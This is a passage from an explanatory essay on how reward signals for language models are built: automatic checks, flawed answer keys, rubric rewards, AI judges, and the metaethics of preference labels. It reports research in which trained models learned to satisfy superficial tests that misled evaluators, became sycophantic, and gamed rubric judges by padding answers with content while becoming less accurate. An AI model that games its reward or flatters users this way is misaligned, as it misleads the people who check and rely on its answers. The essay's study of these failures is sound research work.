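But an automatic check can be as superficial as a hurried labeller's. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because their evaluators relied on similar tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators. Full correctness correlated with those judgements at 0.49. The reward therefore measured something close to whether a program seemed correct after a quick look, and the language model learned to satisfy it. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

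Other checkers have similar gaps. An answer key that lists only final answers will accept a right number reached by bad reasoning. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but a person must still check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Learning truth from examples

A developer might train a reward model on true and false statements, then use it to judge statements for which no answer key exists. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that such models also pick up political bias. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of facts and falsehoods, covering encyclopaedia entries, school science, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each containing a left-leaning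 and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

Left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and training set. The difference was usually greater for larger models and varied by topic. Left-leaning statements had their largest lead on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on tax and the death penalty.

The researchers had removed the few explicitly political examples before training, so those examples can't explain the result. They also trained a simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words. Its scores suggested that wording might explain the lean for everyday facts, but not for the other three sets. The models may have relied on associations from their earlier training on ordinary text, though the paper does not establish the cause.

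The experiment can't show that left-leaning opinions are closer to the truth, because many of the statements express values or policy preferences, for which the training data contained no correct answers. A reward model scores any text, including text on subjects it wasn't trained on. The test is also weak evidence of how accurately the same models would separate true from false claims about school science.

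### When the answer key is wrong

Expert answer keys contain mistakes too. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test language models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of these flags were valid and began a full human review.

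On 12 June, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. So the experts had made or missed errors in a large share of the collection, despite having far more knowledge and time than most labellers. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point, and training against that key would teach it the mistake.

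Epoch AI could find and fix these errors because the solution to a well-stated problem doesn't depend on who wrote the answer key. Another mathematician can solve the problem again and, if the results differ, look for the faulty step. Someone can likewise use medical evidence to check a label that marks the kinder answer about antibiotics as correct. If the label records only that a labeller preferred that answer, the evidence can show that the answer is false, but the label may still be accurate.

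## Do detailed written rubrics and AI judges remove the dependence?

Mathematicians can correct a faulty answer key because the problem has a solution, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. A good reply to someone worried about a rash has to be accurate, mention the right warning signs and be short enough to read. Developers increasingly write such requirements into a rubric and have an AI judge check each answer against it. The rubric then becomes part of the calculation, whereas the usual reward-model loss leaves it out. But someone still has to write, weight and interpret the rubric, and each of these choices can change which answer scores highest.

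### From a constitution to a checklist

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harm with a short list of written principles, which the company called a constitution. A language model used the principles to revise its own answers and then to choose between pairs of answers. Anthropic wanted to make the principles behind the model's behaviour more transparent and to change the objective without collecting new human labels. The AI judge still made one overall choice for each pair, so its label recorded only which answer it chose.

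Later projects grade each requirement separately. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for these conversations, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.

HealthBench is a test, but the same kind of list can also supply the reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model wrote a list for each question, usually with seven or eight criteria, and a second model judged the answers. In the most explicit version of the method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

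r(x, y) = Σ w_j m_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and m_j(x, y) is 1 if the judge decides that answer y meets it and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all the criteria for prompt x. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a key, the formula becomes the automatic check developers use in mathematics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes rubrics as useful even where a key exists, because a key doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

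### Three criteria and two answers

Suppose someone asks how to unblock a kitchen drain, and the criteria are that the answer is correct, clear and safe. One answer recommends a drain cleaner that would work, but its instructions are muddled and don't mention gloves, so it meets only the first criterion. Another clearly explains a harmless method that won't unblock the drain, so it meets only the last two.

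| Weights for correct, clear and safe | Score of the correct answer | Score of the clear, safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The answers and verdicts are the same in every row, but the winner changes when the weight on correctness falls below 2. A developer who decides 3 is too high can lower it and recalculate every score without hiring labellers again.

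Anyone who knows the weights and all six verdicts can work out which answer wins, but nobody can work out the verdicts from the winner alone. Each answer can meet any combination of the three criteria, so a pair has 8 × 8 = 64 possible patterns of verdicts. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first answer wins in 26 of them. A label recording that win doesn't show which of the 26 occurred, so it doesn't show whether both answers were correct, only the winner was, or neither was. With equal weights, the winner could even be incorrect and the loser correct, as in the last row of the table. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss of information as the reason for judging one criterion at a time.

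A checklist score also has a fixed zero, which a Bradley–Terry score lacks. An answer that scores 0 has met none of the criteria, regardless of the other answers. Adding near-copies of a rival answer doesn't change the score. Gunjal and colleagues say that dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts, but this only puts them on the same scale. A score of 0.6 on a demanding list may reflect a better answer than 0.9 on an easy one.

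During training, the effect of an answer's score still depends on how the other answers score. The algorithm Gunjal and colleagues used has the policy write 16 answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the 16. An answer that scores 0.6 becomes more likely if the average is 0.4 and less likely if the average is 0.8.

### Who writes the criteria?

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics because few human-written ones existed. The models usually worked from a reference answer to each question, which stood in for an expert's guidance. To test how much the source of a rubric matters, the researchers trained models on different rubrics for the same health questions and scored them on part of HealthBench. The model trained on physicians' criteria scored 34.8%. Models trained on criteria written by a language model scored 35.9% when the criteria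 were based on reference answers and 32.0% when they were not. The expert information in a rubric seems to have mattered more than who wrote it, although the first two scores are too close to rank.

One of their published examples shows how much a model can add to the reference answer. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably a mistake for "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer says that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The model wrote seven criteria, one of which gives credit for explaining how "immulcifiers" change solubility. Under the researchers' training weights, the reference answer itself would score only about 0.36. Half of that would come from avoiding a mistake about ionic compounds, which the answer doesn't discuss. A low score is reasonable because the question asks for an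 explanation, but most of the standard comes from the model's interpretation of the question.

Specialists can write the list instead, although they may still disagree about what satisfies it. For *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well reward models judge legal answers, annotators with legal training wrote the criteria. Fixed rules or a language model then scored the answers. The researchers paired answers whose scores clearly differed, and kept a pair only if a human checker agreed about which was better. When people rechecked 5% of the pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts, agreement was still only about 80%.

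### How much should each criterion count?

Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand. An essential criterion counted for 1, an important one for 0.7 and an optional one for 0.3, while avoiding a listed pitfall earned 0.9. When they removed the labels marking each criterion's importance in a later comparison, the trained model's HealthBench score went from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights evidently made little difference on average. We'd expect this if the better answer usually met more of the criteria, whatever their weights, but the weights do decide the result for pairs like the two drain answers.

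The researchers also tried showing the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, but it leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge, and nobody can see what weights it used.

Weights can also come from data. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used the constitution that Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into a checklist of 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Three smaller models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of answers on each behaviour and also ranked the same answers using the constitution as guidance. For each model, the researchers fitted the weights that best predicted its rankings from its scores.

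They used only 89 of the 329 items, mainly because many of the others described behaviour that rarely or never appeared in the answers. The choice of candidates therefore influenced this reward too.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but when three models judged by it, the weight on sycophancy fitted to their rankings was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's positive weight doesn't prove that sycophancy itself raised an answer's rank, because sycophantic answers may share some other attractive quality that the 89 items miss. Training on the fitted reward would still have encouraged sycophancy, and the researchers could see this before they began training.

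They then replaced the fitted weight with a penalty. To measure the effect, they asked each trained model to rate the same piece of writing after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty made the two ratings much closer for all three models. It also worked for written arguments, although the training examples contained only poems and mathematical solutions. Human preference labels can favour sycophancy too, but an ordinary reward model has no separate sycophancy weight that a developer could change.

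A checklist can also keep out a bias that its items can't express. Gaebler and colleagues altered a growing share of preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Language models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with the checklist changed little. The checklist has an item for treating men and women differently, but none that records which of them benefits, so fitting it to the altered labels couldn't easily produce a reward for the stereotype. Some of the bias could still get through other items that correlate with stereotyped answers.

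None of this determines the right weights. When the researchers raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more harmful, so someone has to decide how high to set it. Gaebler and colleagues say their method doesn't settle which priorities a model should have.

### Do judges read the same list in the same way?

Even with a fixed list, the choice of judge affects what a model learns. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the lists from *Rubrics as Rewards* with each of five AI judges. Before training, the model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench. Afterwards, it scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, the models trained on the science lists scored between 0.345 and 0.406.

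No judge was best for everything. In medicine, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338, almost level with the best judge, but its science model had the lowest score of the five. On HealthBench, it produced the best results on communication and emergency referrals, while GPT-4o-mini did better on hedging and complex responses.

These differences could reflect disagreement about individual criteria or about how to weigh them. The experiment can't separate the two, because each judge saw the whole list but gave one overall rating. The HealthBench figures also appear to come from one training run per judge, so chance may explain part of the spread. GPT-4o-mini's grading may have contributed too, since it graded every model, including the one it had trained, but the order stayed similar when an unrelated model regraded the answers.

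Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tried combining two judges. Averaging the ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, which was worse than using DeepSeek alone. The score rose to 0.347 when they ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. Their best method used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, ignored large disagreements and gave more weight to the more confident judge. It scored 0.364 on HealthBench and 0.412 on GPQA Diamond, though the improvement in science over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant.

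The method's results depend heavily on how much disagreement it tolerates. In a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring only 2% lowered it to 0.273. This inconsistency suggests that luck played some part. The researchers acknowledge that discarding disputed answers also has a drawback. If one judge spots a dangerous error and the other misses it, the answer may drop out of training, and the policy learns nothing from the correct judgment.

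Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on individual criteria by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, after weighting. The disagreements were mostly about vaguer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and seldom about facts or firm constraints. The researchers also compared 50 pairs of whole answers and agreed with GPT-4o about the winner in 96% of them. Errors on individual criteria often don't change the winner, and they were especially unlikely to here because the dataset deliberately included very good and very bad answers to each question.

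### Rubrics inferred from old labels

A developer who already has preference labels can try to recover the criteria behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. If "prefer the longer answer" were among the most successful principles, that would reveal a bias in the labels.

Other researchers use inferred criteria to judge new answers. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares the winning and losing answers, cites passages that might explain the choice, and writes criteria from them. A judge then applies the criteria to the same pair, and the researchers keep them only if the judge picks the original winner. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar test on criteria for judging generated images. If the criteria don't lead to the same choice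 the human made, the system revises them, and eventually discards them if they keep failing.

This test can remove the wrong criteria. Suppose a labeller preferred the kinder answer about antibiotics because she didn't notice that its main claim was false. A list that puts medical accuracy first would select the other answer and fail the test, while a list about warmth and practical advice would pass. The resulting rubric would make it look as if she had deliberately valued warmth over accuracy, although she may have cared about accuracy and missed the error.

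Many lists of criteria can also explain the same label, just as 26 patterns of verdicts could explain why one drain answer won. *CDRRM* reports that removing some of the criteria from an existing dataset and retraining a reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points, and concludes that many of the criteria were redundant. The result also means that accuracy at predicting labels is weak evidence of which criteria the labellers used.

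Inferred lists still have practical advantages. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that they raised AI judges' agreement with people's choices between images by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. A person can also read an inferred list and delete a criterion that looks wrong, which is much harder with the internal weights of a reward model. But that correction requires knowledge or values from outside the labels.

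### Learning the list instead of its purpose

A policy trained on a checklist learns to do whatever earns points, whether or not that improves its answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* at Scale AI, the data company where Gunjal and colleagues developed their method. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, to score its answers. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts.

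With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the reward calculated from the three checkers' verdicts levelled off. Early in training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge had just begun to mark as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges' most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, despite instructions to fail the criterion unless the answer met every part. They also gave credit for claims the answer only implied, and for text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

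Better judging doesn't help if the list leaves something out. The researchers asked the three checkers to compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model, and to rate the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. When the checkers had the list, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

| Quality | Change after training |
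|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the composition of the lists explains much of this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it might mislead. A policy can therefore gain points by adding material, and the trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the team didn't train a model on a better-balanced list to test the explanation.

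The checkers' verdicts without the list aren't ground truth either, because they come from AI models, which may penalize long answers more than a patient would. The same model kept improving on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, until training ended. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight is also on criteria that reward the presence of content, so physicians' lists may have the same gap. Whether training improved the model depends on which standard we use, and a doctor would have to read the answers to learn which verdict is closer to the truth.

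Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the list at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to learn one fixed set of tricks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the list before training begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) questions the weighted sum, because an answer can offset a serious failure with points from other criteria. Its method groups related criteria and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. If correctness and safety formed one group, both drain answers would fail it, and the developer would learn that neither was good enough, whereas an ordinary preference label would only show which one the labeler preferred. But the developer must decide which criteria belong together, and a group can't include a criterion that nobody wrote.

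Separate verdicts also make it easier to notice when a policy is gaming the list. In the analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% during training, while the share it met of criteria about truth and unwanted material fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The total reward would have shown only an improvement, but reporting the two groups separately shows that the answers contain more of what the list asks for without being more reliable.

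## Could preference labels still be evidence of what is objectively good?

A preference label can depend on the labeling instructions and still be evidence of something that doesn't depend on them. The number on a thermometer depends on whether the manufacturer chose Celsius or Fahrenheit, but it is still evidence of how warm the room is. Lowering the weight on correctness made a useless method for unblocking a drain beat one that works, and asking about harmlessness instead of helpfulness reversed more than half the labels in *BeaverTails*. These reversals don't show that no answer is really better than another, or that "better" only means "preferred under these instructions".

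### Three meanings of "objective"

A claim can be objective in the sense that its truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Antibiotics wouldn't act on cold viruses even if every doctor believed they did.

People also call a judgement objective when different judges agree on it. Röttger and colleagues made hate speech labels more objective in this sense by giving annotators detailed guidelines, which raised agreement from 74% to 94%.

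Scientists often use "objective" in a third sense, to describe a result that stays the same when the method of measurement changes. The ranking of the three answers about antibiotics was not objective in this sense, because it changed with how often labellers compared each pair.

A claim can be objective in one sense and not in another. A ten-pound note is worth ten pounds only because people accept it, but everyone agrees on its value and every way of checking gives the same result. The number of people who lived in a ruined city 3,000 years ago doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but archaeologists may disagree about it and different methods may give different estimates.

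A label that changes with the rubric fails the third test, but that alone doesn't settle whether an answer's quality is independent of opinion. Philosophers usually call the view that it is independent "realism", though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, they have never agreed on exactly what the word means.

### Does a changing label show that there is no fact?

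Helpfulness and harmlessness may be two real qualities that one answer can have in different amounts. Changing the rubric from one to the other could then change the label. Similarly, a school nurse gets one order when she lines children up by height and another when she lines them up by weight, though both are real qualities. A label that changes with the rubric is therefore not proof of the sceptical conclusion that there is no fact about which answer is better.

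A label is evidence that an answer has some quality if labellers are more likely to choose the answer when it has that quality than when it doesn't. Suppose that 80% of labellers choose the kinder answer whether its medical claim is true or false. Their choices may be good evidence of kindness, but they aren't evidence of whether the claim is true. Now suppose that with a different rubric and more time to check, 70% choose the answer if the claim is true and 20% if it's false. One labeller choosing it then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3.5, which would raise a 50% probability to 78%. The new rubric makes the labels evidence about the claim's truth without affecting whether the claim is true.

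The argument has more force against the idea that one answer is better overall. Even if both qualities are real, there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think people usually know how to trade one value against another in narrow settings, such as weighing quality against cost when buying groceries. But they doubt that every choice is like this, and argue that some options may not be comparable at all. If they're right, there are pairs of answers where neither is better overall. That would follow from the values involved, though, and unstable labels alone wouldn't prove it.

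Even if preference labels are evidence of what is good, they aren't the standard of a good answer. If they were, a developer could make flattery good by editing the guidelines, and a labeller who followed them could never be mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses the distinction between facts and values to make the general point that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people choose or believe, because they could be wrong. Gabriel still thinks there may be good reasons to train AI systems on human judgements, so long as nobody expects the data to determine which judgements are right.

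### Good because preferred, or preferred because good?

Even if a dataset had no such mistakes and labellers always preferred the better answer, we could still ask whether they preferred that answer because it was better or whether their preference made it better.

The question comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks for a standard "by which I may measure actions", and Euthyphro answers that piety is whatever is dear to the gods. But the gods disagree, so the same act could be both pious and impious. Socrates then amends the definition to cover only what all the gods love, as the introduction to Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro* describes. This removes the contradiction, but Socrates goes on to ask whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether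 the acts are pious because the gods love them.

Socrates and Euthyphro can both accept that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but they disagree about which fact explains the other. Socrates thinks the gods detect piety, while Euthyphro thinks their love creates it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* reports that the philosopher Crispin Wright calls this disagreement the "Euthyphro Contrast".

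Suppose a developer pays labellers a bonus for choosing longer answers. If answers are good because labellers prefer them, and preferring an answer just means choosing it, the bonus has made longer answers better. If labellers prefer answers because they are good, the bonus has only made the labels less reliable evidence of which answers are good. Most people would surely say the bonus made the labels less reliable, which suggests they don't think being chosen is what makes an answer good.

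Euthyphro's side is still partly correct. Socrates points out that a thing is being carried because somebody carries it. Likewise, an answer is "preferred" only because a labeller preferred it, so the label can't be wrong about whether the answer was preferred. The mistake is to conclude from this that the answer is good.

### What a label would be on each view

Someone can deny that people's actual choices make answers good and still think that goodness depends on people in some other way. Philosophers disagree about this, and the main views treat preference labels differently.

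| View | What makes an answer good | What a label is | When the label is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes | Fallible evidence of those facts | The labeller missed or misjudged them |
| Response-dependence | The approval it would get from suitable judges in suitable conditions | Evidence of what those judges would approve | Suitable judges would have chosen differently |
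| Constructivism | Principles that come out of a justified procedure | An input to a procedure, or its result | The procedure isn't justified, or the label doesn't fit the principles |
| Expressivism | No special kind of fact: to call an answer good is to express an attitude | An expression of attitude, if it is sincere | The attitude is one that we have reason to reject |
| Error theory | Nothing, if "good" means morally good | A report that assumes a kind of fact that doesn't exist | Whenever it claims that an answer is morally good |

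#### Moral realism

A realist can treat labellers as a doctor treats a diagnostic test, as useful if they are right often enough. But a doctor can check the test against later results, and nobody can check in that way whether a chatbot should help a user write a cruel but truthful letter to a dying parent. Realists can reply that moral judgements can still be checked for factual errors, contradictions and conflicts of interest. Developers can make some of these checks, but they have very little to work with when a label records only which answer the labeller preferred and not why.

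#### Response-dependence

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989, according to the encyclopaedia article *Response-Dependence Theories*. In the standard example, something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A white wall under a red lamp looks red but isn't, so people can be wrong about a quality that depends on how things look to them.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted 1999), the philosopher David Lewis similarly proposes that, roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks who "we" are, which conditions are ideal and what valuing is. Developers have to answer practical versions of these questions when they choose labellers, set the time limit and word the instructions. Their answers could be poor, so on Lewis's view the actual labels don't settle what is valuable.

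Lewis also distinguishes valuing something from believing it to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* reports his argument that if valuing were only a belief, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it. A labeller might enjoy a flattering answer and wish that she didn't, and on Lewis's account only the wish would show what she values. Ordinary preference labels don't separate the enjoyment from the wish.

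Roderick Firth set much stricter conditions in 1952. He proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. According to an encyclopaedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer must know every non-moral fact, be able to vividly perceive or imagine everything relevant, be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise be normal. The knowledge has to be non-moral because the definition would be circular if the observer had to know what is right.

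Labellers are poor substitutes for Firth's observer. They may have two minutes and no internet access, they see only a few lines about someone else's problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some of them rate the same exchange very differently on different occasions. More time and better sources would bring them closer to Firth's observer, so developers have a reason to provide both, but nobody could confirm how close they were. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's observer is so far from human that we can't know its reactions or say why they should bind us.

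Ben-Moshe prefers the impartial spectator of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. People learn to see themselves through others' eyes, then notice that those others are sometimes ill-informed or have something to gain, so they imagine a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter. A careful labeller could attempt this exercise, though it would have to be part of the rubric. If she simply prefers the answer she'd enjoy reading, her label is evidence of her own taste rather than of what that bystander would approve.

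Response-dependence could also allow value to change along with people. If years of talking to agreeable chatbots made everyone fond of flattery, flattery might then count as good. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have produced different values, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort". One way to avoid the problem is to tie value to the dispositions people have now. A developer who keeps collecting new labels from people used to chatbots is instead letting the standard change with their dispositions.

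The comparison with colour is also open to doubt. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, argues that a responsible person reaches a moral view by weighing many considerations, whereas seeing red involves no weighing. If so, a snap choice between two answers may be a poor guide to moral value even when the labeller's eyesight, mood and attention are perfect.

#### Constructivism

Constructivists hold that moral principles result from a suitable procedure and don't describe a moral reality that existed before it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that this broad description also fits response-dependence, and that it's hard to find a narrower one that sets constructivism apart.

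The best-known procedure is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which Gabriel applies to AI. People choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and says they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

Preference labelling is a procedure too, but it wasn't designed to produce principles that everyone could accept. Labellers know who they are, compare answers rather than principles, and follow rules that someone else wrote. The fitting method then combines their judgments using something close to a Borda count, which most developers didn't deliberately choose. A constructivist could accept the results only if somebody justified each of these steps. For Coyne, that means asking when labellers have authority.

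#### Expressivism

Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think that calling something good primarily expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. For Gibbard, the attitude is roughly the acceptance of a norm. Neither thinks that every preference is as good as any other. Blackburn's "quasi-realism" tries to explain how people can deny moral claims, reason with them and defend them well or badly, as they do with statements of fact, even though moral claims express attitudes. An expressivist can therefore say that a labeller was wrong to prefer a flattering answer, though saying so also expresses an attitude.

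Labels made under a rubric are harder to fit to this view, because they may not express the labeller's own moral attitudes. In the opening paper of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. Someone may know that etiquette requires a letter written in the third person to be answered in the third person, and not care. Similarly, a labeller may mark down financial advice because the rules forbid it, while having no objection to it herself. The rule may still express a moral attitude of the developer's.

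#### Error theory

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral claims assume objective values that give everyone reasons to act, regardless of what they want. He thought no such values exist and concluded that the claims are false. If he is right, a label that means "this answer is morally better" would be false too.

Many labels record only whether an answer meets a given standard, which is a much weaker claim than that the answer is objectively good. Mackie accepted that once standards are sufficiently definite, how well a sheepdog or an apple meets them is an objective question. Whether an answer mentions the maximum dose of a medicine, or breaks Sparrow's rule against threats, is the same kind of question. Error theory would therefore leave rubric verdicts largely intact, and would imply only that no fact gives the rubric itself moral authority.

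#### How much does the choice of view matter?

Gabriel thinks the debate over moral realism has limited importance for building AI because, whatever values turn out to be, developers can only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value. He gives reasons to do so that don't require realism, such as that shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate.

None of these views treats a label as correct simply because a labeller produced it, but they support different ways of improving the labelling. Firth's theory supports informing labellers better, while a constructivist might spend the same money on selecting them fairly and giving them a say in the rubric. A developer who ignores the philosophy will still end up choosing between these approaches, perhaps without noticing.

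### Words that people have reason to argue over

Labellers may also disagree because they understand the words in the rubric differently. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie described a class of words that are open to this kind of dispute, including "democracy" and "art". People use these words to praise a complex achievement, but they weigh its parts differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently and still thinks its own use is the best. Gallie held that such disputes can be reasonable, with real arguments and evidence on each side, even though no argument will end them.

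"Helpful" fits this description well. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the fastest way to lose ten kilograms. One labeller thinks that helping means answering the question, another that it means steering the user towards a safer goal, and a third that it means finding out why the user is in such a hurry. All three would agree that a garbled answer is unhelpful, so their ideas of helping overlap, but they disagree about which parts of it matter most.

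"Harmful" fits less exactly, because Gallie was writing about achievements. But people argue in much the same way about whether offence counts as harm, or whether a chatbot harms an adult by helping him take a risk he has chosen. Researchers sometimes acknowledge this. Kirk and colleagues quote an Anthropic project that declined to define "harmful" because it is "a complex and subjective concept". They also note that an early OpenAI paper by Ziegler and colleagues calls the evaluation of a summary subjective and, on the same page, discusses reducing the "noise" in labels by averaging more of them. Averaging can reduce random errors, but it can't settle a dispute about what makes a summary good.

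Not every disagreement is of Gallie's kind. Labellers who miss the false claim about antibiotics don't have a different idea of helpfulness, and would probably change their choice if somebody pointed out the error. A dispute is more likely to be about the concept if it continues after everyone knows the facts and has read the same instructions. In that case, a developer who writes a detailed definition is taking a side, though doing so may be sensible.

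### When does agreement count as evidence?

Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for majority voting on facts, assumes that labellers judge independently, which matters as much as their accuracy.

Suppose eleven labellers share a rubric that gives the right verdict on 60% of questions. Each labeller follows the rubric 95% of the time and otherwise chooses the opposite verdict. The table compares these labellers with independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, and with independent judges who are each right 40% of the time.

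| Eleven judges | How often two of them agree | How often each is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, fairly good | 52% | 60% | 75% |
| Independent, fairly poor | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Following the same rubric | 90.5% | 59% | 60% |

The labellers who share a rubric agree with one another far more than the independent judges do, yet their majority is less reliable than that of the fairly good independent judges. Nearly all of their agreement comes from the rubric, so when the rubric is wrong, they are wrong together. Increasing each panel to 101 people would raise the accuracy of the fairly good independent judges' majority to about 98% and lower that of the independent judges who are usually wrong to about 2%. The rubric group's majority would stay at 60% because the extra labellers would follow the same rubric.

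The table also shows that a developer without an answer key couldn't use agreement to tell good judges from poor ones, because the first two groups agree equally often.

Labellers can also share errors that don't come from a rubric. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of labellers who mostly fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. A vote among them will approve harmful answers however many take part. Ben-Moshe describes a deeper version of the problem, in which well-informed members of a slaveholding society might try hard to be impartial between everyone concerned but count only other slaveholders as "everyone". They would agree with one another and be badly wrong. He thinks a fully impartial spectator would include everyone an action affects.

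Labels may be better evidence when they come from the people affected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that those most at risk from a harm tend to know more about it, which could justify giving their labels extra weight on grounds of accuracy alone. A developer could also look for agreement between groups that don't share instructions. If doctors using a checklist, patients using none and carers in another country all prefer the same answer, a single faulty rubric can't explain the agreement. The groups might still share a prejudice, but their agreement is much better evidence than the same number of labels from people who all read the same instructions.

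Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is right, so it can't help show that a right answer exists. A large majority therefore won't persuade anyone who doubts that moral questions have right answers. Coyne holds that a vote can also settle a question fairly without tracking any prior fact, but the theorem doesn't help justify using a vote that way.

### Many rules fit the same labels

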